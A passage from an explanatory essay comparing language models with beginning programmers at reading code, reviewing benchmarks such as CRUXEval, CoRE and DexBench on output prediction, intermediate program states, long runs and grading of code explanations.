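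Altering a question is a stricter test. Suppose somebody swaps the two conditions in the question about `and`, so the program reads the first item before it checks the length. The list is empty, so Python now stops with an error. A reader who relies on the familiar pattern will still answer "safe". Such changes lower some models' scores. But each change tests only for a shortcut that somebody has thought of, and a teacher who knows the shortcuts students take may not think of the ones a machine would use.

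When a model has to write a program's output itself, it can't succeed by eliminating implausible options. The six leading models got five of 162 open answers wrong, on questions they had all answered correctly when given options. Qwen2.5 7B scored 83% on the full set with options and 63% on the open questions. A model can still reach the right output through faulty reasoning, and a grader who checks only the output won't notice.

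## Output prediction on short and long runs

Sixty questions are too few to measure a low error rate, and beginners' programs finish after a few steps. Benchmarks, standard test sets for comparing AI systems, can have hundreds of programs, some of which repeat a loop a thousand times. Running each program gives the correct output, so software can mark the answers.

### How an execution benchmark works

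Meta's team used CRUXEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, to measure the effect of training on execution traces. To build the benchmark, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had the language model Code Llama write 102,000 Python functions, with five inputs for each. Every function had to use one of 69 ready-made operations on text, lists or dictionaries (a dictionary stores values under labels). The researchers filtered out functions that were longer than 300 characters, used decimals, needed more than trivial arithmetic or could give different results on different runs, then chose 800 of the rest at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. They aimed to include only problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without extra memory.

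Here is one of the functions, slightly simplified:

```python
def f(text):
    text = text.rstrip("a")
    text = text.rstrip("e")
    return text
```

The operation `rstrip("a")` removes every "a" from the end of a text. The output-prediction task is to say what the function returns for "xxxxaaee". The first step, `rstrip("a")`, removes nothing because the text ends in "e". The second removes both "e"s, so the answer is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which the function would return if the two steps were reversed.

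In the input-prediction question, the model must find an input that makes the function return "xxxxaa". GPT-4 correctly gave "xxxxaae". "xxxxaa" would not work, because the first step would remove its last two letters. Several inputs can be right, so the software runs the function on the model's answer and checks the result.

This scoring needs no human judgement, but it can penalise errors other than misreading the code. On the public CRUXEval leaderboard, an answer in the wrong format counts as incorrect even if it contains the right value.

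### Scores since 2024

In early 2024, GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs and 67% of the inputs right when it answered directly. When it wrote out its steps first, it got about 82% and 75%. The best downloadable models got 44% and 47% without writing out steps.

On 54 of the 800 output questions, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts even with written steps. Some of its mistakes were on very easy code. For example, it gave a wrong answer about a short function that takes a number and returns "Half Life" if the number is above 0, below 1000 and different from 6174, and "Not found" otherwise.

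For the number 6173, GPT-4 predicted the output "Half Life". The correct output is "Not found", because 6173 isn't below 1000. After a month, a student who has learned `if` and `and` could choose correctly between the two possible texts. GPT-4 still failed when Gu and colleagues rewrote the condition or changed the texts.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, got 94.13% of the outputs right. Meta's Code World Model scored about the same when it reasoned freely in words. Both models date from 2025, so the strongest models of October 2026 may well do better. However, the benchmark was published in January 2024 and could also have entered their training data.

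Many of the remaining errors involve text. *Debugging code world models* measured Meta's model at 85.0% in a different set-up and found that 73% of the model's wrong predictions were on questions with text answers, though these made up 46% of the benchmark. Gu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had trouble with text partly because it reads text as tokens, so this is one of the few areas where a beginner may have an advantage.

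Models that write code better don't always predict its output better. WizardCoder, a version of Code Llama with further training, scored 73.2% on a test of writing short functions, compared with 53.7% for the original, but did not do significantly better on CRUXEval. Among models without such training, those that wrote better code also tended to predict outputs better.

CRUXEval no longer separates strong models very well, and its functions finish quickly. Another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, also tests output prediction, but uses more complicated functions that people wrote for programming competitions, as Qin and colleagues explain.

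### One program with two inputs

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, gave models the same program with a short and a long run. Here is the main loop of one of their programs, rewritten more compactly and with clearer names:

```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
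    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

The input `S` is a text of 0s and 1s. On each pass, Python works out both values to the right of `=` before it changes either variable, and then adds `ones` to `total`. For the input 00110, the loop makes five passes:

| Character | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
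| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. It solves a contest problem about combining binary digits, but filling in the table doesn't require knowing that. For the long run, the input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop makes 1,002 passes and the program prints 251502.

The benchmark has 400 cases like this one, based on 371 programs in Python and C++. Each case consists of four tasks:

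- predict the final output for the short run;
- predict the final output for the long run;
- give the values of chosen variables at a fixed point inside a loop during the long run;
- give the values of the same variables just after that loop ends.

The last two tasks require the program's state at a checkpoint. In the example, the checkpoint inside the loop comes after 501 passes, when `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500. After the loop, `total` is 251,502 and `ones` is 2. An answer counts as correct only if every requested value is right.

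Chen and colleagues tested four models, three of them with reasoning both on and off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was OpenAI's minimal reasoning setting. No model could run code or use other tools. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and reasoning | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
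| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

The figures leave out 49 of the 11,200 planned answers because the models returned no response. Counting these as wrong lowers each figure by at most one percentage point.

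Reasoning made a bigger difference than the choice of model. It added 33 to 55 percentage points to the overall scores, and Qwen3.8 27B, which scored lowest among the models with reasoning on, beat GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning. One would expect this if a model needs written steps to follow a long calculation, because the prompt asked for the output alone and a model with reasoning off had little chance to write any steps. However, the companies' settings may allow very different amounts of reasoning, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared fairly between models.

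The long runs were clearly harder too. Across all settings, there were 2,397 pairs of answers, each for a short and a long run of the same Python program. The model was right only on the short run in 528 pairs and only on the long run in 147. For models with high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26.

### Why long runs might be harder

A simple explanation is compounding error. Suppose a model traces a loop pass by pass, gets each pass right with probability *p*, and never recovers from a mistake. If mistakes on different passes are independent, the chance of a correct final state after *n* passes is

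*p*ⁿ.

A model with 99.9% accuracy per pass has a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) of getting all five passes right in a short run. Over 1,000 passes, the chance falls to about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the model would fail most of the long runs. To succeed on 77% of runs with 1,000 passes, it would need an accuracy of about 99.974% per pass, or one mistake in about 3,800 passes.

But this calculation doesn't fit the results very well if the other cases resemble the string example. If all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on short runs were slips in tracing five passes, its accuracy would be about 98.6% per pass, and it would almost never trace 1,002 passes correctly. Yet it got 77% of the long runs right. Some of its failures on short runs probably had other causes, such as misreading the program, and on many of the long runs it may have found a quicker way than tracing every pass.

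The long string example has a shortcut. As the input alternates between 0 and 1, the value of `ones` goes 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6, 2 and so on. Every second value is 2, while the others go up by 2 each time until they reach 1,000. The total is therefore

(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000) + 501 × 2 = 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502.

A reader who notices the pattern after eight passes can skip the other 994. This shortcut wouldn't work on an irregular input of the same length, so the number of passes is a poor measure of the reader's work.

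Another experiment also fits poorly with simple compounding. Fang and colleagues joined CRUXEval functions so that the result of one became the input of the next. If mistakes were independent, and each function remained as hard as it was alone, accuracy should have fallen as follows:

| | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, measured | 94.1% | 79.1% | 79.3% |
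| DeepSeek-R1, expected | 94.1% | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| QwQ-32B, measured | 82.6% | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| QwQ-32B, expected | 82.6% | 68.3% | 56.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than expected with two functions but no worse with three than with two. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, did better than expected in both cases. One reason may be that mistakes don't always change the result. In one example, the first function returns only "space" or "no", so a model could trace it incorrectly and still pass the right word to the next function.

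Chen and colleagues warn that their results do not show that longer runs caused the errors, because changing the input can also change which branches the program takes, how large its numbers become and how long the answer is. In the string example, one answer has one digit and the other has six. They did not run a cleaner experiment that varied only the number of passes. They also recorded only one answer per question from each model setting, so they could not measure how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

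The checkpoint tasks also differ from the output tasks in that they use a modified program and require several labelled values. In the string example, the state after the loop includes the final output and two more values, so getting all of it right is at least as hard as getting the output right. This may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 77.0% to 63.5%.

The researchers also tested whether errors were more likely when a model would have to track more information, measured as the size of the program state summed over the whole run. After controlling for the length of the run and the largest state, they found no evidence that a larger sum made errors more likely. The three measures were closely correlated, so this result doesn't rule out compounding error, but it doesn't add support for it either.

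In a small follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol received a correct rule about each of 12 difficult long runs, such as a formula linking one pass to the next. Its score rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when it gave only the output, and stayed at 24 when it also had to explain its answer. In some answers, the model stated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic, copying or reading the input. A student who made those mistakes would lose marks, but it would be odd to say they didn't understand the program.

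### Code from real software

Contest programs are difficult but usually self-contained. Code in ordinary software often depends on functions in other files and handles complicated objects with many named parts. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) introduces RE2-Bench, a benchmark for testing whether these features make code harder to follow.

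The study measured each problem in nine ways, including the number of conditions, how deeply loops were nested and how often the code called outside libraries. A problem went into the high-complexity group if at least six measures were in the top quarter, and into the low-complexity group if at least six were in the bottom quarter. None of the problems from CRUXEval or the other earlier benchmarks in the study was in the high-complexity group.

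The researchers tested five models on 250 problems from each group. Four of these also took the test with reasoning turned off or set to low, and the fifth, Meta's Code World Model, took it in an earlier version from before its later training. Average accuracy on output prediction across all ten settings fell from 72.29% on the low-complexity problems to 36.13% on the high-complexity ones. These are the results for the five models at their full reasoning settings:

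| Model | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.2% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6% | 38.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.6% | 37.2% |
| Code World Model | 69.6% | 34.0% |

Other researchers found a similar drop in smaller models. In *CodeSense* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 75% of the outputs right on CRUXEval but only 37% on code from real software.

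Part of the difficulty is putting the answer in the right form. Liu and colleagues normally gave the models a template that named the parts of the result and left the values blank. When they removed the templates, average accuracy for the five models fell from 39.0% to 23.6% on the high-complexity problems, but only from 74.5% to 72.2% on the low-complexity ones. The marking was also strict. In one case, the earlier version of the Code World Model followed the code correctly but answered with the number 0 instead of the text "0", and software marked the answer wrong.

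Turning off reasoning made much less difference here than in the tests with short and long runs. It lowered overall output accuracy by 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 2.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference was probably smaller because the prompt told every model to execute the program step by step and included a worked example, so a model could still write out the steps in its answer with reasoning off.

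### When the reasoning never ends

Written steps can also prevent a model from answering. Developers limit how many tokens a model may write in one response, and a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, studied how often this happens in seven small models (7 to 32 billion parameters) limited to about 32,000 tokens per response.

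Most of the models rarely ran out of tokens on CRUXEval's output questions, but several often did on the input questions, even though those answers are just as short. This may be because predicting an output only requires following the code to its end, while finding an input may involve trying one candidate after another.

Models that ran out of tokens were usually repeating themselves. Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the responses that ran out contained a passage that repeated at least three times in a row and covered at least 2,000 characters. Fang and colleagues show an example in which a model repeats the same words about whether the code might be correct after all until it reaches the limit. But of the responses that used more than 16,000 tokens on reasoning and still reached an answer, 99% contained no such repetition.

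Some of these models could have answered if their reasoning had been stopped in time. When the researchers cut off the reasoning at a suitable point and made the model answer, one of NVIDIA's models gained almost 20 percentage points on average across six sets of coding tasks. Some models did better with reasoning turned off, but the Qwen3 models scored 34 points higher on CRUXEval with it on, averaged over input and output prediction.

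All seven models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Running out of tokens could also have affected the results on long runs. Chen and colleagues had no record of why each response ended, so they could not say how many wrong answers came from models that ran out of tokens. At least five responses contained reasoning but no answer. A teacher would not conclude that a student who failed a question by running out of time had misunderstood the code.

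### Which of these programs a beginner could try

A beginning student could attempt some of CRUXEval. The function about 6173 needs only a condition, and others use simple loops over a list. But the benchmark's designers built each function around one of 69 built-in Python operations, and a student one month into a course would not know most of them. In the experiment with Code Llama's functions, students mentioned unfamiliar Python more often than any other obstacle. A fair comparison would have to give students a list explaining what each operation does.

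We can't infer how people would score on CRUXEval from the way its problems were filtered. Gu and colleagues wrote that a university computer science graduate could solve the problems, but they described this as their opinion. The closest human figure discussed so far comes from Le and colleagues, whose undergraduates scored 40% on functions that are about as long as CRUXEval's but may be harder or easier. Even so, a model that gets 94% of CRUXEval's outputs right is very unlikely to be worse than a beginner at this task.

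Most of the programs with short and long runs are far beyond a first course. Of the 400 cases, 318 use programs for problems rated hard in LiveCodeBench, and another 22 come from difficult contest problems. Cyclomatic complexity, a rough measure of a program's branching, is usually one more than the number of decisions in the program. The six-line program that finds the smallest number has one loop and one condition, so its complexity is 3. The median for the Python programs from LiveCodeBench was 16, and one had a complexity of 212.

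The remaining 60 cases are 30 textbook algorithms and 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The routine has a value of 88, and a teacher would not give it to a student after one month of study. On this routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 tasks right, and no other setting got any right.

The string example is an exception because its loop is about as simple as the six-line program. A careful beginner could trace the short input in a few minutes if they knew the rule for changing two variables at once. The long input requires 1,002 passes, which would take almost three hours at ten seconds each, and a beginner who traced each pass with 99.9% accuracy would probably make a mistake. A model's failure on such a run therefore doesn't show that it is worse than a beginner.

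The short runs are more relevant to Brooks's claim. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93% of their outputs without running any code, mostly for programs that a beginner could hardly read. With minimal reasoning it predicted 46%, so the comparison would be much less one-sided if both the model and the student had to answer immediately. Chen and colleagues asked for checkpoint states only in the long runs, so their figures of 65.5% and 63.5% don't show how often the model would give the correct value of `m` after the first pass of a six-line program.

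## Right answers with wrong intermediate steps

If a model answers that the six-line program prints 1, it may have followed the loop, recognised it or guessed. To find out more, researchers can swap the program for a different one that does the same job and see whether the answer is still right. They can also ask for the variables' values partway through the run.

### Sorting instead of searching

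This program also finds the smallest number in a list:

```python
numbers = [3, 1, 2]
ordered = sorted(numbers)
m = ordered[0]
print(m)
```

The operation `sorted` makes a new list with the numbers in increasing order, here [1, 2, 3], and the next line takes the first item. The two programs are equivalent implementations, meaning they give the same result for every input. A reader who can follow both will say each prints 1.

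The two programs have different intermediate values. In the loop version, `m` is 3 after the first pass, while in the sorting version `m` is never 3. Someone who recognises that both programs find the smallest number can predict every output, but may still think that `m` is 1 after the loop's first pass. A student who traces carefully but has never seen `sorted` will get the loop's intermediate values right and fail on the second program.

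*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced REval, an early benchmark with questions about intermediate steps. Given a program, an input and one line of the program, a model must predict whether the line runs, what value and type a variable has afterwards, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of 15 models, was right 88% of the time about whether the line runs and 71% of the time about the variable. It predicted the output correctly more often (83%) than the next line (58%).

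REval also has a consistency score. A model gets full marks for answering all four questions in a set correctly, and partial marks if its right answers all come before its wrong ones. It gets nothing if it answers a later question correctly after getting an earlier one wrong. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, and the average was 10.3. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and nearly all the scores come from prompts that did not ask for written steps.

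### Many versions of sixty problems

*CoRE*, a benchmark from April 2026, applies both checks. To build it, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write 7,308 solutions to 1,044 programming problems. They kept solutions that passed the problem's tests, had a minimum amount of branching, and did not share too many of their tokens with other solutions to the same problem. Experts then checked the remaining solutions, which left 255 programs for 60 problems, or about four per problem.

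For the intermediate questions, the researchers recorded execution traces and asked five language models to pick the steps where a reader would most likely go wrong. A typical question asks for a variable's value at the end of the third pass through a loop. The researchers took the correct answers from the traces, and experts reviewed the final set of 243 questions.

Eight models from 2025 took the test. These are their scores when the prompt told them to execute the program step by step:

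| Model | Outputs right, on average | Problems with every output right | Intermediate questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 94.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 88.5% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.4% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88.0% | 51.6% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2% | 34.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 12.1% | 18.9% |

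In the second column, a problem counts only if the model gives the right output for every version and every test input, which is about 33 answers per problem. A model that made occasional slips would score much lower on this measure than in the first column, even if changes of version had no effect on it. The drop between the columns therefore may not reflect a lack of robustness to changes of version, which is how Gao and colleagues interpret it. Asking the same number of questions about a single version would separate the two causes.

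Models usually did best on programs written by models from the same company, apparently helped by the familiar style. OpenAI's models, for instance, scored 98.2% on code from OpenAI's models and noticeably less on other code. But some of the difference may come from the problems themselves. The benchmark has 74 programs from OpenAI's models and only 21 from Qwen, so the companies' programs can't all cover the same problems.

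On the problems where GPT-5 got every output right, it answered about 63% of the intermediate questions correctly, according to the published averages. With a prompt that asked directly for the answer, the figure was only 19%. Gao and colleagues use the term "superficial execution" for right outputs with wrong intermediate answers.

### Wrong states or unclear questions

Seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on the intermediate questions, although the share of problems on which they got every output right ranged from 34% to 88%. If the intermediate questions measured how well a model follows a program, the models that are better at predicting outputs should have scored higher on them.

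Most models did not do clearly better on the intermediate questions for a problem when they had predicted all of its outputs correctly. Claude 4.5 answered about 64% of the intermediate questions correctly whether or not it had got all the outputs right. GPT-5 did worse on problems where it had got all the outputs right, answering 63% correctly compared with 76% on the others, though there were few others.

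One explanation is that perhaps a third of the questions are unclear, or that the marking rejects reasonable answers to them. The researchers gave the question-writing models an example that shows how this could happen. The program adds up the numbers in each row of a table, and stops reading a row when it reaches −1. The question is what the total is after the program stops reading the row [10, −1, 5]. The official answer is 16, because earlier rows had already contributed 6. A reader who follows the code correctly but takes that row to be the whole input will answer 10.

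Five experts checked the questions and agreed closely with each other. But Gao and colleagues don't report how people score on them, so nobody can say how far 65% is from the best possible result. Less importantly, it is unclear why the strict scores are all multiples of 1/91 when the benchmark has 60 problems.

The 19% figure doesn't hold for language models in general. With the direct prompt, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen-3 all scored below 30% on intermediate questions, while the other four models scored above 60%. Claude 3.7 was among those four, although it got every output right on just 12% of problems with the same prompt. Perhaps only some models wrote out steps without being told to.

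### Changing the input so that a line runs

DexBench, also from April 2026, tests whether a model knows what would have to change for a program to behave differently. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues built its 445 pairs of tasks from short Python programs and gave them to 13 models in *The Path Not Taken* (2026).

Suppose the list in the six-line program is [1, 3, 2]. The first number is the smallest, so line 5, `m = n`, never runs. In the forward task, the model has to list the lines that run, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In the backward task, it has to change the list so that line 5 also runs, for example by replacing the 2 with a 0.

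To solve the backward task reliably, a reader has to know that the comparison on line 4 controls whether line 5 runs, and that the comparison succeeds only if a later number is smaller than `m`. This is causal knowledge because it covers what would happen if something changed, which a memorised pair of input and output doesn't. A reader can still sometimes succeed by luck. Shuffling the three numbers at random makes line 5 run two times out of three, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that never listed the right lines still found a working input for 13% of the programs taken from CRUXEval.

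Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The last column below shows how often it would have solved both tasks if its success on one had nothing to do with its success on the other:

| Source of the programs | Lines that run | New input | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval (298) | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| HumanEval (100) | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| PythonSaga (47) | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |

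HumanEval is a set of hand-written programming problems, and PythonSaga has harder ones with more deeply nested code. Hasanov and colleagues emphasise that doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. But the table suggests that the two results were almost unrelated within each set of programs, which is a stronger claim. That would be strange if both depended mainly on how well Claude understood a given program.

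The leading models lost most of their marks for reasons that have little to do with following a program. Of the 83 errors in Claude's forward answers, 46 involved listing a line that the measuring tool doesn't count as executable, such as a comment. Only four were mistakes about a calculation, a condition or a built-in operation. Of GPT-5 Mini's 77 errors in the backward task, 72 were blank replies or answers in the wrong format.

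One program counts how often a chosen letter appears in "abbkebaniuuwrzvr" and enters a loop only if the count is even and above zero. Claude worked out this condition correctly and listed five letters that it thought would meet it. Three of them would have worked, but it chose "b", which appears three times, after counting four. The error was in counting letters, a weakness that earlier tests had already found in language models.

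All 13 models date from 2025 or before. Claude's 94.3% on the backward task for CRUXEval programs is hard to explain by memorised outputs, because the published benchmark doesn't contain the inputs Claude had to produce. The score is therefore some of the better evidence that a strong model can reason about a short program's conditions.

### Experts read the explanations

A more laborious method is to have people read the explanation a model writes before reaching a right answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, did this for nine models and 479 contest programs. Experts labelled each explanation three times without knowing which model had written it. They labelled an explanation sound if it correctly described how the program got from its input to its output.

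| Model | Outputs right | Right outputs with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

A right output was very good evidence of correct reasoning for the two strongest models, which date from late 2025, but hardly any evidence for the weakest. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that the contest programs, published in 2024, may have been in those two models' training data. A model could also reach an answer in one way and then write a sound explanation that played no part in reaching it.

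The same study is better known for finding that accuracy fell by as much as 70 percentage points when the researchers rewrote programs without changing what they compute. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had some of the largest drops. Accuracy fell most with loop unrolling, which takes the last pass or two out of a loop and writes them after it as separate lines.

These drops look suspiciously similar across models. After unrolling, every model kept between about 24% and 33% of its original score. This pattern would appear if the researchers could unroll loops in only about 30% of the programs and counted the rest as failures. The paper doesn't give the number of programs altered, so this is a guess, but the 70-point figure is weak evidence until someone settles the question. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that models mostly handled such rewrites well, with a few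 unexpected exceptions among leading models.

### Pattern matching or skipped steps

When a model gives the right output but gets the intermediate states wrong, sceptics attribute this to pattern matching. They argue that the model has seen so many similar programs that it can produce a likely output without working out what the code does. The better scores on code from the same company fit this explanation. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) also supports it, finding that even the best model was partly influenced by how similar two programs looked when judging whether they did the same thing.

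According to *SCRBench* (2026), strong models are now almost always right when asked directly whether two programs are equivalent, but a yes or no doesn't show that they understood each difference between the programs. Weak models can look better than they are if they favour one answer. GPT-4.1-nano nearly always answered no, so it recognised 99% of the pairs that were not equivalent but only 12% of those that were.

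The rival explanation is that good readers skip steps. An experienced programmer can recognise the six-line loop and answer 1 without tracing it, but might have to go back and look if unexpectedly asked what `m` was after the first pass. This wouldn't mean they didn't understand the program, because they used a correct general fact about it, which is arguably a better kind of understanding than a trace.

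The two explanations can be tested by giving the reader time to go back, since a programmer who skipped the steps can then fill them in. GPT-5's rise from 19% to 63% fits skipping, because most of the missing intermediate values appeared once the model was prompted to write out its steps. The remaining 37% is harder to explain this way, because the model was asked for exactly the value it got wrong. Unclear questions may account for much of that 37%, but probably not all of it.

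They also differ on programs that almost match a familiar pattern. Suppose the loop begins `for n in numbers[:-1]:`, which leaves out the last item. For the list [3, 2, 1], the program now prints 2. A reader who relies on the general look of the loop will say 1. A competent reader checks that the shortcut applies before using it, so they notice the `[:-1]` and trace the program instead. A good test would mix such programs with ordinary ones, ask for each program's output and one intermediate value, and give the same questions to people.

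Researchers could also look for the intermediate values inside the model and check whether changing them changes the output. The experiments that moved activations between layers came close to this, but they used a small model and very short programs.

Even with high reasoning, the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right output but a wrong state inside the loop in at least 46 of 400 cases, judging by its scores on the long runs that Chen and colleagues tested. It may have reached some of those outputs through legitimate shortcuts, such as the formula for the alternating string of 0s and 1s.

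On present evidence, pattern matching explains small models' answers well. It explains those of the strongest models of late 2025 poorly, at least when they write out their steps, because their explanations are nearly always sound and they can usually give an input that would make the program take another branch. When these models answer without writing out steps, pattern matching may or may not explain their answers.

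### Whether students are more consistent

The REval paper says, without giving data, that people are unlikely to get a later question right after failing the earlier one it depends on. Studies of beginners make this doubtful. Lister, Fidge and Teague found a few students who could explain programs but did badly at tracing them, and other students have written working programs but couldn't answer simple questions about them. Much like the models, these students had the right result but lacked some of the steps.

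Beginners also take shortcuts that don't apply. Many apparently did so on the 2004 exam question about two arrays, when they missed where the loop stopped. Overlooking the `[:-1]` in the altered loop above would be the same kind of mistake.

These studies didn't ask students for both the output and the intermediate values of the same run, so they can't show how often students are inconsistent in CoRE's sense. Such a test would be easy to set, since a trace table already records every value. A beginner may well be more consistent than a model, because a student after a month of programming knows few patterns to recognise and can usually get the output only by working through the steps.

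## Stating a program's purpose and finding its faults

Understanding a program also means seeing what it is for and whether it has a fault, which a trace may not show. The two code examples in Brooks's 2018 essay test this. He gave no input for either, so readers had to make one up before they could trace the code.

### Brooks's two pieces of code

In the first example, Brooks sent two colleagues a one-line list reversal with its names removed. He also left out the definition of a type that the code used, which made the puzzle harder. The colleague who solved it started from small clues. One variable held a value only temporarily while two others changed, which suggested a swap. The loop stopped when another variable became empty, which suggested the end of a list.

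The second is a function of about a dozen lines from TextEdit, the Mac's text editor. It compares two text encodings, which are schemes for storing characters as numbers. Brooks read it without looking up any of the other functions it used. He worked out that a sorting routine elsewhere must use it to decide which of two encodings comes first, and that it doesn't sort anything itself, although the comment above it suggests that it does. He also guessed that TextEdit runs on other systems besides the Mac. He guaranteed that no AI program of the time could deduce as much in a few minutes.

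One of Brooks's inferences seems to be wrong, so even an expert's account of what code is for needs checking. The code puts Unicode encodings at the top of the list, and he took this as a preference for encodings that use one byte per character. But a single byte can distinguish only 256 characters, far fewer than Unicode contains.

These examples set a higher standard than his 2017 sentence about the beginning student. Few students meet linked lists in their first month, and one of the two professionals didn't solve the first puzzle. There seems to be no published test of a current language model on either piece of code. Such a test would now prove little, because the code and its explanation have been on a public website since 2018 and may be in the models' training data.

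### Working out a purpose without names

This Python function does the same job as Brooks's first example:

```python
def f(p):
    q = None
    while p is not None:
        r = p[1]
        p[1] = q
        q = p
        p = r
    return q
```

It works on a linked list, in which each item holds a value and a link to the next item. Here `p[1]` is the link, and `None` marks the end of the list. Suppose the items are red, green and blue:

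| Pass | `r` saves | The current item now links to | `q` afterwards | `p` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | nothing | red | green |
| 2 | blue | red | green | blue |
| 3 | nothing | green | blue | nothing |

A reader could get from the code to its purpose like this:

1. Each pass moves `p` to the item that used to come next, and the loop stops when there isn't one. The loop therefore visits every item once, in order.
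2. The line `p[1] = q` changes the current item's link. Since `q` is the item from the previous pass, every item now links back to the one before it.
3. The only job of `r` is to save the next item, which the function would otherwise lose when it changed the link.
4. The function returns the last item, and the links lead from there back to the first.

So the function reverses the list. The table shows this for three colours, but the reader has to notice that the same argument works for any number. Knowing that programmers often want to reverse lists also helps.

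"It reverses a list" leaves out the important fact that the function changes the original list. Any other part of the program that still treats red as the start will now get a list with only one item. Whether a good explanation has to mention this depends on who is asking.

### How to grade an explanation

Denny (2024) writes in *Explaining Code with a Purpose* that subjective grading has discouraged teachers from using "explain in plain English" questions.

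*Code Generation Based Grading* (2023) proposes a way to grade students' explanations of code automatically. A language model writes new code from the explanation, and software tests that code. For a program that reverses a list, the model should be able to write correct code from "reverses the list", but the code it writes from "returns the last item" will fail the tests. Denny tried the same idea in an introductory course, where it also gave students practice in writing prompts.

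The method can misjudge an explanation. A student could write "save the link, point the item at the previous one, move on, and return the last item". A model could turn that into working code, but a teacher would give it few marks because it doesn't state the purpose. The model might also write working code from a vague explanation, or faulty code from a good one.

Researchers who grade thousands of explanations often measure how many words each one shares with a reference text. One such measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. "Reverses a linked list" has four words, "returns the list in reverse order" has six, and their longest shared sequence is one word, "list". The score is 2 × 1 / (4 + 6), or 20 out of 100, although both descriptions are correct. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large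 Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026), four general-purpose language models averaged 18 to 20 on this measure for ordinary code. Such scores can't show how good an explanation is, though a drop after a change to the code may still be informative.

A third method is to have a language model mark the answers. This is probably closer to what a teacher would do, but it depends on the model's own understanding.

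### How well models state a purpose

Tran (2023) reports in *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* that people rated language models' explanations of code as significantly more accurate and easier to understand than students' explanations. However, such ratings can favour fluent writing.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarise code with and without its original names. Some of the code was functions from programming contests. The rest was classes, which are groups of related functions and data, such as a program for a game. GPT-4o marked the summaries against reference texts, including its own summaries. These are the scores out of 100:

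| Model | Contest functions, original names | Names removed | Whole classes, original names | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 70.1 | 87.3 | 58.7 |
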